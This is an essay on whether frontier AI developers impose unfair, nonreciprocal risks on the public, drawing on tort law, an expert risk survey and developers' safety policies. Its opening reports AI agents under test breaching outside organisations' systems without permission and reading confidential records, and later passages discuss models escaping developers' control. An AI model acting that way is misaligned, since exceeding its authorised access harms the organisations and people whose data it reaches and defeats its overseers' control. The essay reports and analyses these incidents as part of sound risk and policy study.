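In 2026, developers' AI agents, which carry out computer tasks with little supervision, entered the systems of several outside organisations without permission. In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others (The Indian Express, *Bypassing firewalls, AI agents accessed data of Indian firms*). Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Anthropic later raised its count to at least four cases, and OpenAI apologised for the hacking of an Australian government website (The Indian Express, *Rogue AI agents accessed confidential Indian business records, CERT-In says*).

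In October, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, said that AI companies had told it of similar intrusions into Indian organisations. The agents had read business records, including personal data and confidential material. CERT-In named neither the companies nor the organisations. The Indian Express reports that none of the organisations had noticed the intrusions, which the AI companies found in internal reviews.

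These cases harmed the organisations and, in India, anyone whose personal data was in the records. Hugging Face works in the AI industry, but it counts as part of the public here because it does not train frontier models. None of the reports suggests that the victims had endangered OpenAI or Anthropic.

The agents exploited ordinary security lapses at the Indian organisations, so a developer might reply that the organisations were careless. But a company with weak security endangers itself and its customers, not the developer whose agent breaks in. Fletcher notes that when careless victims endanger only themselves, any reason for refusing them compensation has to come from outside his theory.

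These incidents show that a developer can lose control of an agent during a test, which gives some support to the first premise. But reading confidential records is far less serious than killing people, and these limited harms do not measure the risk of catastrophe.

For larger harms, the main evidence is expert opinion. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. For most questions, the experts rated only the risks they knew about.

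The experts scored how vulnerable each of seven groups was to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). AI users and "affected stakeholders", the people AI affects indirectly, had median scores of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. General-purpose AI developers, which include frontier developers, typically scored 3 or 4. Saeri and colleagues attribute the developers' scores to lawsuits, damaged reputations and regulation rather than the direct harms to users and other people.

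The experts also scored each group's responsibility for addressing the risks. General-purpose developers had a median score of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and affected stakeholders had 2 or 3 for most of them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's summary page, calls this a "responsibility gap". According to the page, such a gap is normal in aviation and nuclear power, where the public is also more vulnerable than the engineers. It adds that those industries compensate with enforced standards and liability rules.

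The vulnerability scores support the claim that the harm would fall mainly on the public, but they don't measure how much risk the public imposes on others. A group could be both very vulnerable and very dangerous. The responsibility scores are more relevant because the experts had to consider how far each group causes the harm, but they combined this with the group's ability and duty to help. Governments and regulators also scored 4 or 5, although they don't train the models.

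The experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. If companies and governments took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, that estimate fell to 12%, but no risk fell below 5%.

A catastrophe in this study could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so a 10% chance of catastrophe is not a 10% chance of mass death. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. The figures are much better evidence that informed people take the risk seriously than of its size. That is probably enough to support the first premise,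 which is only that the risk is serious.

### Developers would die too

An AI catastrophe could kill the people who caused it. If developers' staff face the same danger as everyone else, calling the risk one-sided may seem odd.

Häggström's main example is useful here, though he uses it for a different purpose. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to open for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. He would die too, so he is as exposed as you are. But you are doing nothing that endangers him, so the two of you are not imposing risks on each other.

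Suppose another taxi, with one passenger, is waiting on the far side, and its driver wants to jump at the same moment. Each jump carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in both cars.

| Person | Chance of dying if both taxis jump | Risk this person imposes on each of the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver of the first taxi | About 2% | 1% |
| Driver of the second taxi | About 2% | 1% |
| Any passenger | About 2% | None |

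The drivers and passengers all face the same chance of death, but only the drivers endanger anyone. On Fletcher's account, the drivers have no claim against each other, while every passenger has a claim against both drivers. Competing developers are much like the drivers, and the public is much like the passengers.

Shared exposure matters in other ways. You have more reason to trust a driver who sits in the car than one who steers it remotely, because he dies if he has misjudged the gap. But he may care more about the five minutes than you do, or be more willing to gamble. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of human extinction that a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI. Häggström reports that Aaronson puts his own at 2%. Aaronson's sharing the risk does not reassure someone who would accept only a one-in-a-million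 chance.

Häggström adds that a limit of 2% means little if each new model uses it up again. If every release has an independent chance p of ending the human species, then

chance of surviving n releases = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each release has a 2% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving 35 releases is about 49%. Several developers could each stay within a risk limit that seems tolerable to them and together make it more likely than not that everyone dies.

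Häggström uses the taxi example to argue that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver when deciding whether to release GPT-5. Nobody has reliable odds for a new model, as the driver does for his jump. A rogue AI could kill eight billion people rather than four, and the driver at least asks his passengers. Häggström allows that a new model may also do far more good than a taxi that arrives five minutes early. This weakens the comparison more than he suggests, since a driver might be right to jump if he were taking a dying passenger to hospital.

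Developers and the public are not equally exposed to lesser disasters. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with the risks companies had disclosed to American investors. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had made such filings both before and after. Half of these incidents were of a type the company never disclosed. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as malfunctions and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and damage to news media.

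American law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, so Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that the filings record risks to the companies and leave out much of the harm to everyone else. This suggests that some harms to the public cost a company so little that it doesn't think investors need to know about them. But the study measures disclosures, not costs, and some companies may have left out costs they should have reported. The study also excludes private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and covers many systems that are not frontier AI, such as Tesla's driver assistance.

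### Whether users are like motorists

Many millions of people use AI, and some pay for it. Motorists have no claim against one another for the ordinary risks of driving, so perhaps AI users have no such claim against developers.

The comparison with motorists fails because motorists lose their claims against one another by endangering one another. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve a covering letter does not endanger anyone at the company that runs it. She is more like an airline passenger. If a family flew with an airline on holiday last year and one of its aircraft crashes into their house, they still have a claim, because buying a ticket did not endanger the pilot.

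The objector could reply that customers pay for the research that makes frontier AI dangerous. Suppose that a billion customers contribute equally to developer A and that, as in the earlier example, A adds 0.5% a year to everyone's chance of death. If all of this risk belonged to the customers, each one's share would be

0.5% ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1 in 200 billion

A would then impose a billion times as much risk on each customer as that customer helps to impose on A's staff. In reality, the shares would be less equal, and a large investor or a company that spends heavily on A's models might be responsible for a noticeable part of the risk. But an ordinary subscriber's share is too small to make the risks reciprocal.

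The experts in the Delphi study gave users some responsibility, though it is unclear how much, because Saeri and colleagues describe it as moderate at most in their results but as moderate to high for many risks in their discussion. Some users impose serious risks. A man who uses a model to make a lethal virus endangers everyone, including the developer's staff, and he would have a weak claim if the developer's next model injured him. His behaviour does not affect the claims of people who use the same model to plan meals.

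Paying customers also differ from the rest of the public in having a contract with the developer, which could specify who pays for some kinds of harm. Fletcher leaves strict liability for defective products out of his theory for a similar reason. He thinks that making the manufacturer pay works as a form of insurance and raises a different question of fairness, because manufacturers and consumers do business with each other. So a subscriber's claim may depend partly on the terms of the subscription and on whether she had a real choice about accepting them.

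People who don't use AI have made no such agreement. Fletcher discusses a close parallel, *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), in which the California Supreme Court extended strict liability for defective cars to bystanders. The court stressed that bystanders cannot protect themselves against a defect in someone else's car. Fletcher thinks the underlying question in such cases is whether motorists as a whole should pay more for their cars so that manufacturers can compensate pedestrians.

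If AI users are like motorists, non-users are like pedestrians. If developers had to compensate non-users, subscription prices might rise, and users would then bear part of the cost of the risk they help fund. So even if the comparison with motorists were right, it would weaken only users' claims, and people who have never used a chatbot would still have theirs.

### Whether the benefits make up for the risk

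AI may also help people who never use it, such as a patient who takes a medicine AI helped discover. Whether this benefit answers the public's claim depends on why mutual risks are fair.

If people lose their claims by waiving them, benefiting from a risk makes little difference to whether they keep those claims. The patient hasn't given up any of her own security in return for the freedom to endanger developers. Like the household under the rescue helicopter, she has benefited from a one-sided risk without agreeing to bear the loss.

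Mutual advantage gives more weight to benefits, but it requires each person to gain. Suppose AI leads to medicines that halve everyone's chance of dying from illness, while A adds its 0.5% a year. An elderly man's chance of dying from illness falls from 4% to 2%, so his overall risk falls by 1.5 percentage points. A ten-year-old girl's chance falls from 0.02% to 0.01%, but her overall risk rises by 0.49 points. Total deaths might fall, but the arrangement would leave her worse off.

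Aaronson accepts a 2% risk because AI might also save humanity from other threats. If it prevented a pandemic that would otherwise have killed the girl, she would gain too. So the objection could succeed on this ground if the benefits were large enough and reached everyone. There is some reason to doubt that they would reach everyone, since the experts in the Delphi study saw an 18% chance by 2030 of catastrophic harm from AI that concentrates power and distributes its benefits unfairly. Even if everyone gained, Keating would still have those who benefit share the cost when someone is injured.

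Slavny's Benefit Principle would also divide the cost according to how much each person gains. The elderly man might have to bear a small part of his own loss if A's model injured him, but A's owners would presumably bear much more. The girl has gained nothing overall, so she would bear none of her own loss.

Ripstein's standard of reciprocal care, which is based on equal freedom, leads to yet another answer. The benefits would not excuse a careless developer, but a careful one would owe nothing for the harm it caused, even to people who gained nothing from its work. This conflicts with Fletcher's rule itself more than it addresses the argument about benefits.

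If the concern is domination, the main question is who controls the risk. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical Risk for AI*, distinguish between deciding on a risk, benefiting from it and being exposed to it. A developer's chief executive is in all three positions. A user benefits and is exposed but does not decide, and some people are only exposed. Douglas and colleagues argue that people who cannot decide depend on those who can, so they are in danger of being dominated by them.

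They think the ethical responsibilities of decision-makers can stop this dependence from becoming domination, which seems too optimistic. The enslaved man's kind master has ethical responsibilities too, but nobody can make the master meet them. Large benefits don't change this, because the patient who takes the new medicine still has no say over the next model.

### Emissions and other everyday dangers

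Ordinary people drive, fly and heat their homes, and the resulting emissions contribute to climate change, which could kill many people, including AI developers. The public may therefore impose more risk on AI developers than the second premise assumes.

But developers drive, fly and heat their homes as well. Let e be the risk that one person's emissions impose on another, and let r be the risk that a chief executive adds by deciding to train frontier models. If you and she have similar habits, then

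risk from the executive to you = e + r

risk from you to the executive = e

Your emissions and hers offset each other, which leaves r. If you fly more than she does, your e is larger than hers, but the risks would be reciprocal only if the difference were as dangerous as a frontier model. Her company also runs data centres that use a great deal of energy. Saeri and colleagues report a chance of catastrophe above 10% for five risks, including environmental harm, even with pragmatic precautions.

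People have claims as individuals, so one person's claim doesn't depend on the risks other people impose. The objection would be more plausible if the public were a single party, since the emissions of eight billion people together may endanger a developer's staff as much as frontier AI does. But a woman in a village without electricity has done almost nothing to warm the planet. Denying her compensation because other people fly would be like denying the cook in A's canteen her claim against B because of what A's engineers do.

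Fletcher would probably have rejected the objection too, since he counted air pollution as a nonreciprocal risk. The neighbours of the cement company in *Boomer* presumably drove cars and heated their houses, but that didn't make the risks they imposed equal to the factory's.

The public includes everyone who does not develop frontier AI, and some of its members are more dangerous than most. A laboratory that experiments on lethal viruses could start a pandemic that kills a developer's staff, and the developer's model could help someone start one that kills the laboratory's. If the two events are similarly likely, the risks may well be reciprocal. A government with nuclear weapons might also endanger developers as much as they endanger its officials. The second premise is therefore true of almost every person but not of every organisation, and a developer that relies on an exception should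 have to show that the claimant is one.

### Government permission and consent

Elected governments know about frontier AI and allow companies to develop it, so perhaps the public has already accepted the risk.

The law can permit an activity and still require those who carry it out to compensate the people it harms, as the rules for reservoirs and flights over houses show. A legislature could go further and abolish the public's claims against developers. Whether that would be fair to the people who lost their claims would depend largely on whether they had meaningfully consented to it.

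Häggström doubts that individual consent to the release of an AI model is possible. A patient who refuses an operation decides mainly about her own body, but a person who could block a release would be deciding for eight billion others. If everyone had such a veto, no project that affects many people could go ahead. But Hansson argues that it is wrong to speak of informed consent without the right to opt out. Häggström concludes that the medical idea of consent doesn't suit projects on this scale. He finds the closest parallel in geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate, which would also affect almost everyone.

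He still thinks the public must consent collectively. This would require democratic elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. In August 2025, he wrote that neither condition was met. He would want such consent even if AI never caused a catastrophe, because success would disrupt the labour market and transform the rest of society.

This is a high standard, and governments built motorways and nuclear power stations without meeting it. Voters choose between parties with policies on hundreds of subjects, and few technologies have ever dominated an election. A defender of the present arrangements could say that people consent to such decisions by taking part in a system that lets them remove the government afterwards. Häggström could answer that a motorway threatens far fewer people than AI does, and that it is reasonable to ask for clearer consent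 when more is at stake.

National elections also leave out most of the people at risk. Most leading frontier developers are American, and people in India whose records their agents may have read cannot vote in American elections. Even an American election fought entirely over AI would not show that Indians had accepted the risk. Häggström wants strict regulation in the United States first and binding international agreements soon afterwards. An agreement between elected governments would come closer to collective consent, though it would not represent people whose governments are unelected.

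Opinion surveys are a weaker substitute. Häggström says polls suggest that a silent majority, at least in the West, favours slowing the race towards superintelligence. He cites press reports from 2023 on American opinion and from 2025 on Britain, where the public wanted stricter AI rules than the government did. Such results depend heavily on how the pollster words the question, and people may not have thought about it before. These polls also don't measure opinion in India or Nigeria. But they count against the claim that governments permit frontier AI because their voters want them to.

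A poll showing that most people accepted the risk would not amount to consent either. If 60% accepted it, the other 40% would face it without having agreed. An election can bind a minority more fairly than a poll can, partly because the losing side can try to reverse the result in the next election. That reason is much weaker for a decision that could kill everyone, since there might not be another election.

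## Whether a rival's greater risk can justify a developer's own

A developer that cannot show that the public has accepted its risk may point instead to a more dangerous rival. If it offers this as an excuse, it admits that taking the risk was impermissible but denies that anyone should hold it to account. If it offers this as a justification, it claims that taking the risk was permissible. A justification requires more than an excuse, because the developer must give the people at risk some reason to accept what it is doing.

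Developers and their defenders can make several claims of this kind:

- Everyone in the industry does this.
- Our risk is smaller than theirs.
- Their models have already raised the background risk, so ours add little.
- If we held back, someone more reckless would take our place.

The last claim is the displacement argument. One developer could make all four claims at once, but they depend on different facts. For example, a company may follow normal industry practice and still add a great deal of risk, or it may add very little risk without displacing anyone.

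### Everyone in the industry does this

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court considered whether a company that followed industry custom could still be liable. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when they ran into a gale, and two of the barges sank. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed the forecast that persuaded other tugs to take shelter. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway. He reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device, so courts must decide what reasonable care requires.

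The T.J. Hooper case suggests that a risk to others doesn't become acceptable just because everyone in a trade imposes it. Tug companies saved money by leaving out radios, while much of the loss from a sunken barge fell on the owners of the barge and its cargo. Every company had the same reason to take too little care, so their common practice was poor evidence that they took enough. Frontier developers have a similar reason to spend too little time on safety.

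Custom still matters despite this case. Courts generally treat a company's failure to follow its industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). A developer will probably have trouble in court if it skips a test that all its rivals run, and it may have trouble even if nobody runs the test.

The case also doesn't establish how much care AI developers should take. A tugboat radio cost little compared with a barge full of coal. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026 at about 20%. Whether every developer should accept that overhead depends on how much danger the monitoring removes.

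Fletcher gives custom more authority than Hand did. He says that a negligent driver creates more risk than people who drive "in the customary way". On that account, a trade's normal practice sets the standard, so it is hard to see how the whole trade could be negligent. But custom within a group affects only its members' claims against each other. The owners of the sunken barges did not run tugs, so what tug companies tolerated from one another could not reduce what they owed the barge owners. Fletcher can therefore reach Hand's result for a different reason.

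Custom in frontier AI depends on very few companies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic was the first to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, and that these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. If three or four of the largest developers weaken their frameworks, the custom weakens too. If one of them then cited the custom in its defense, it would be relying partly on its own decision.

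### Ours is smaller than theirs

In *Bierczynski v. Rogers* (1968), two teenagers raced along a public road. One lost control and hit another car, injuring the people in it. The other stopped without hitting anything. The Delaware Supreme Court held both drivers liable because anyone who joins a race on a public road is responsible for the harm it causes to people who aren't racing.

Under the more general rule in section 876 of the second *Restatement of Torts*, a person is liable for harm that someone else causes if the two acted together in wrongdoing, or if he knowingly gave the other substantial help or encouragement to do wrong. He is also liable if he gave substantial help and his own conduct breached a duty to the victim.

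Suppose one of the racers had been driving at 70 miles an hour and the other at 90. The slower driver would have been less dangerous, but he would also have been responsible for some of the danger from the faster car, because its driver was going 90 partly because someone was racing him. That seems right morally as well as legally, since people who push each other into taking risks are each responsible for more than the risk they take themselves.

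The argument is harder to apply to AI developers. The two teenagers had chosen to race each other, and racing on a public road was negligent in itself. AI developers mostly haven't agreed to race, and competing for customers is legal. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that one company's irresponsible practices may weaken other companies' incentives to be careful, but weakening those incentives falls short of encouraging carelessness. If two pizzerias promise delivery in half an hour and one pizzeria's driver speeds and hits a cyclist, few people would expect the other pizzeria to pay. A careful developer would probably not be liable for a reckless rival's catastrophe merely because the two were competing.

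However, a developer may be responsible for its own risk even if it isn't responsible for anyone else's. If someone breaks your finger, it is no defence that somebody else broke your arm. In the earlier example, developer A adds 0.5% a year to everyone's chance of death and developer C adds 2%. A member of the public has a claim against A regardless of what C does.

Comparing the two developers also makes A's risk look smaller than it is. If A exposes each of eight billion people to an extra 0.5% annual chance of death, it can expect to kill 40 million people a year, which seems modest only beside C's 160 million.

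The difference in size does matter for other purposes. A regulator with few inspectors should start with C. And if a catastrophe happened and nobody could tell whose model had caused it, it might be fair to divide the bill in proportion to the risks, so that A paid

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 2) = 20%

of the total. A smaller risk can therefore justify a smaller bill. It could justify the activity itself only if the risk was small enough to be acceptable whatever C did.

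### Theirs has already raised the background

Developers call the danger from existing models the baseline or background risk, which suggests that people have to accept it. In Fletcher's view, people must accept background risks because they impose them on one another. A teacher who has never trained a model did not help create the danger from a rival's model, so it is not a background risk she has to accept. If it were, the first developer to endanger her would make it easier for a second to justify endangering her too.

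A better version of the claim is that a new model makes little difference because the danger is already available elsewhere. Suppose a rival's model will explain to anyone how to make a certain poison. If your model explains it equally well, a would-be poisoner gains almost nothing from also having yours, so your release adds very little risk.

This reasoning doesn't carry over well to models that might escape their developers' control. If a rival is training a model that has a 1% chance of escaping and you train another, yours adds its own chance of escaping, which the rival's model doesn't reduce. So a developer that claims its model adds little danger should first say which danger it means.

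It is odd to excuse both developers because each would have created the risk without the other. Suppose two locksmiths who have never met each give a burglar a key to your house. Each can truthfully say that the burglar would have got in without him. But if the burglar uses the first locksmith's key, you have an obvious complaint against that locksmith, and the second key does not answer it. When two people each make the same harm possible, it can be true that neither made a difference alone, even though the harm is entirely due to the two of them.

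A developer that releases a model with a dangerous ability may add less danger if a rival's model already has that ability. It still adds some, even if nobody is worse off on the day of release. If the rival runs its model on its own servers, it can add safeguards later or withdraw the model, and either correction is less useful once a second model has the same ability.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

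Three of the leading developers have written some version of this reasoning into their safety policies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a section on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. If another company releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

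OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, said more briefly that "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line the next day. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI still used the Framework to rate its model Astra in September, and its *Safety* page shows no replacement in posts up to 9 November.

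OpenAI's conditions do restrain it. If two developers both promised to stay more protective than any rival they were responding to, neither could cite the other's safeguards as a reason to adopt weaker ones. But if another developer makes no such promise, the rest can still respond by lowering their safeguards to just above its level. The condition also compares safeguards rather than risks, so a very capable model with slightly better safeguards could be far more dangerous than the weaker model that prompted the change.

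Under the Framework, OpenAI itself decides whether an increase in risk is "meaningful". Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the document demands, encourages, discourages or merely allows, and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. That conclusion covers the whole Framework, and in the section on marginal risk OpenAI at least says openly that it might relax its requirements.

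Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risks from the company's own systems are "relatively lower when keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems." Anthropic may use this argument to go ahead even if the risk from the whole industry is high. It must then publish how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve the report.

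Anthropic also promises to disclose when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total. This is useful because a reader who sees only the comparison might never learn how large the total is. The word "unavoidably" is less convincing, because Anthropic's rivals could avoid imposing the risks that Anthropic can't avoid. If a rival's policy also treated the risks from Anthropic's models as unavoidable, each company would be treating the other's decisions as fixed, although each could change its own.

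Google DeepMind's wording is milder. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, warns that some safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection." This describes how much the safeguards help and doesn't say that the company will drop them. Google DeepMind (2025) earlier made the same point about security, which it called a collective-action problem. The point is fair for theft, because a spy who can't steal one company's model may steal another's, so a single well-guarded company protects the public less than it seems to. But a company's precautions against its own model escaping would work whatever other companies did.

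The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lets a company do less testing if its new model is no more dangerous than a reference model whose own risks are acceptable. A reckless rival's model can't serve as the reference, so its release doesn't lower the standard for other developers. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an example framework based on the Code that includes a heading for "Similarly safe or safer models".

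A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers models subject to the Act. It states that the *Preparedness Framework* will continue to define OpenAI's own approach, including where that approach goes further than the law. The *Preparedness Framework*'s section on marginal risk is therefore part of OpenAI's voluntary policy.

### How small additions build up

A rule that allows each release to add a little to the existing risk has a further problem, because each release also becomes part of the existing risk for the next one. Suppose the public faces a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, and every new release may add up to 10% of whatever the risk is at the time. After n releases, the risk can reach

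1% × 1.1ⁿ

After eight releases, the risk is about 2.1%, more than double its original level, even though every developer followed the rule and could say that its own release made only a small difference. Each release raises the baseline for the next, and nothing in the rule brings the risk back down.

The outcome depends on what the 10% refers to:

| Number of releases | Each may add 10% of the current risk | Each may add 10% of the original risk | All together may add 10% of the original risk |
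| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 8 | 2.1% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 16 | 4.6% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 24 | 9.8% | 3.4% | 1.1% |

Using the original risk as a fixed baseline slows the growth of total risk but doesn't stop it. Only a limit on the total stops it, and the developers or someone else must divide that limit among them. A company that looks only at its own release can't know whether the total is within the limit.

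The companies already use fixed baselines for some purposes. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological or chemical threats compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons gives, as an example baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If the companies instead compared each model with last month's models, many small improvements could take models from harmless to lethal without crossing a threshold. This is also a reason not to measure safeguards by what rivals are doing this year.

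The 10% figure does not appear in these policies, and OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase might exclude a step that large. But smaller steps would cause the same problem. If each release raised the risk by 2%, the risk would double after 35 releases, or in about four years if nine companies each released one model a year. The only protection is to assess the combined risk of all the releases, which a company doesn't have to do when it assesses its own marginal risk.

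### If we held back, someone worse would take our place

Unlike the other three arguments, the displacement argument is that people are safer with the developer than they would be without it. Anthropic argues that if one company paused to put safety measures in place while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful ones could no longer study how to make AI safe. Anthropic says that this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for.

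Suppose a reckless company owns a dam above a village, and the dam has a 4% chance of bursting each year. A more careful company builds a second dam on the same river, with a 1% chance of bursting each year. The second dam takes some of the water and some of the customers, so the first company stores less water and the chance that its dam bursts falls to 2.5%. The villagers now face a total risk of about 3.5% a year, which is lower than the 4% they faced with one dam.

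But the first company might store more water to win its customers back. If that raises its risk to 4.5%, the total rises to about 5.5%.

| What the careful company does | Risk from the reckless company | Risk from the careful company | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays out | 4% | None | 4% |
| Builds, and the rival cuts back | 2.5% | 1% | About 3.5% |
| Builds, and the rival carries on as before | 4% | 1% | About 5% |
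| Builds, and the rival speeds up | 4.5% | 1% | About 5.5% |

Being four times safer than the rival is therefore not enough. If r is the risk the careful company adds and d is the amount by which it reduces its rival's risk, the total falls only if

d > r

The careful company has to be fairly confident about how its rival will react. Suppose it thinks the rival will either cut back to 2.5% or speed up to 4.5%, and let q be the chance that it cuts back. The total that villagers can expect is

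3.5q + 5.5(1 − q)

percent, which is below 4 only if q is more than 75%. Someone who thinks the two reactions are equally likely should stay out.

Whether AI developers can be that confident depends on how displacing a rival is supposed to reduce risk. Winning a rival's customers reduces its income, which may slow it down. But a laboratory with few customers can still train a dangerous model if investors keep paying for it. Winning customers is even less useful against misuse, because someone who wants to build a weapon will look for the model with the weakest safeguards, however small its market share.

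Anthropic puts more weight on influence. It hopes to improve the industry by setting an example, solving technical problems, and lobbying through industry groups and with governments. There is some evidence that this works, since developers read and borrow from one another's safety policies. The 11 companies that GovAI counts adopted their frameworks after Anthropic did, and according to a note in OpenAI's Framework, two of its internal reports parallel ones in Anthropic's policy. OpenAI also credits Meta with informing its criteria for which risks to track.

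Rivals may also borrow the weaker parts of a careful company's policy. OpenAI published its section on marginal risk in April 2025, and in February 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to keep its own risks acceptable whatever other developers did. The dates don't show that one followed the other's example. But if a careful company can raise standards by example, it can presumably lower them the same way, and it has to count that among its effects on rivals. It should also count the effect of adding a competitor, since extra teams in the race model usually make the others less careful.

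The sharpest criticism of Anthropic's argument concerned the change to its policy. According to GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the new version, one reader objected that the old policy could have said it depended on other companies making similar commitments, but did not. The reader wrote that "the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy is of course massive".

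*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the policy's drafting, responds to this kind of complaint. It says that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers weren't adhering to similar ones. It concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause on its own, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

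The dispute bears on the displacement argument as well as on Anthropic's reputation. That argument depends on the careful company staying careful, because the public gains nothing if the company becomes as dangerous as the rival it displaces. If its safeguards weaken whenever a rival refuses to match them, the company will be least careful when it faces less careful rivals, which is when it claims to be most needed.

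Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such arguments, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does. In other cases, including a close race against a careless competitor, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

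It is also unclear whether a pause would be as harmful as Anthropic fears. Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and kept its largest planned training run on hold. This shows that a leading developer can hold back without waiting for the rest, though two weeks is too short to show whether rivals would take over during a longer pause. A developer could also keep studying and selling its existing models without training a more capable one, which would preserve some of its income and much of its safety research. It might still lose the ability to study dangers that appear only in newer models, so Anthropic's worry has some basis. But that worry is a much stronger reason to stay fairly close to the frontier than to push it forward.

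### What the displacement argument can say to each person

Anthropic writes that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole." This is much closer to Fletcher's paradigm of reasonableness than to reciprocity, because the test is what is best for everyone taken together. Anthropic also says in the policy that it aims to ensure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs for the world as a whole.

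Whether the argument succeeds depends on the danger to the public, not on the risks the developers impose on each other. If the reckless company's dam could never damage anything the careful company owned, the case for the second dam would be just as good, because the villagers would face the same danger. If the two dams could flood each other but the second did nothing to make the first safer, the risks between the companies might be perfectly reciprocal, but the villagers would be in more danger. When a developer says its rival endangers it too, it gives a reason why the rival might have no claim against it, but it doesn't justify the risk it imposes on the public.

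A villager has a claim against each company for the harm its own dam does to her. The careful company can tell her that she faces a risk of 3.5% instead of 4%. If true, this is a strong answer to the complaint that the company should never have built its dam, because it meets the condition that a risk should benefit the person exposed to it. Custom or a smaller risk alone would not meet that condition.

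Displacing a rival's greater risk does not defeat the villager's claim for compensation. If the second dam bursts and destroys her house, the careful company's water did the damage, and she posed no danger to the company. Displacement can make an activity worth allowing, as sheltering at the dock was, but it doesn't follow that the victims should bear the cost. Compensation also can't help a villager who drowns, so the argument for allowing the dam needs to be sound.

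Total risk can also fall while some people's risk rises. Suppose one family lives in a side valley that only the second dam can flood. The first dam never threatened them, so their risk rises from zero to 1% while everyone else's falls. The careful company can tell this family only that it has made other people safer, and it would need a separate argument to justify putting the family at risk for that. An AI developer could be in the same position toward the patients of a hospital that depends on its models and has no connection with its rival's.

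Even a villager whose risk falls could ask whether the careful company needed to impose so much risk. If another layer of concrete would cut the risk from its dam to 0.5% without changing the rival's response, her total risk would be about 3%. Displacement justifies only the danger needed to reduce the rival's risk. She could also ask whether the company could have reduced that risk without building a dam, for instance by supporting a law that made the rival strengthen its dam. Anthropic's likely reply is that building frontier models gives it more influence on laws and on other developers. That may be true, but Anthropic is claiming a benefit from its own existence, so it should have to provide unusually good evidence.

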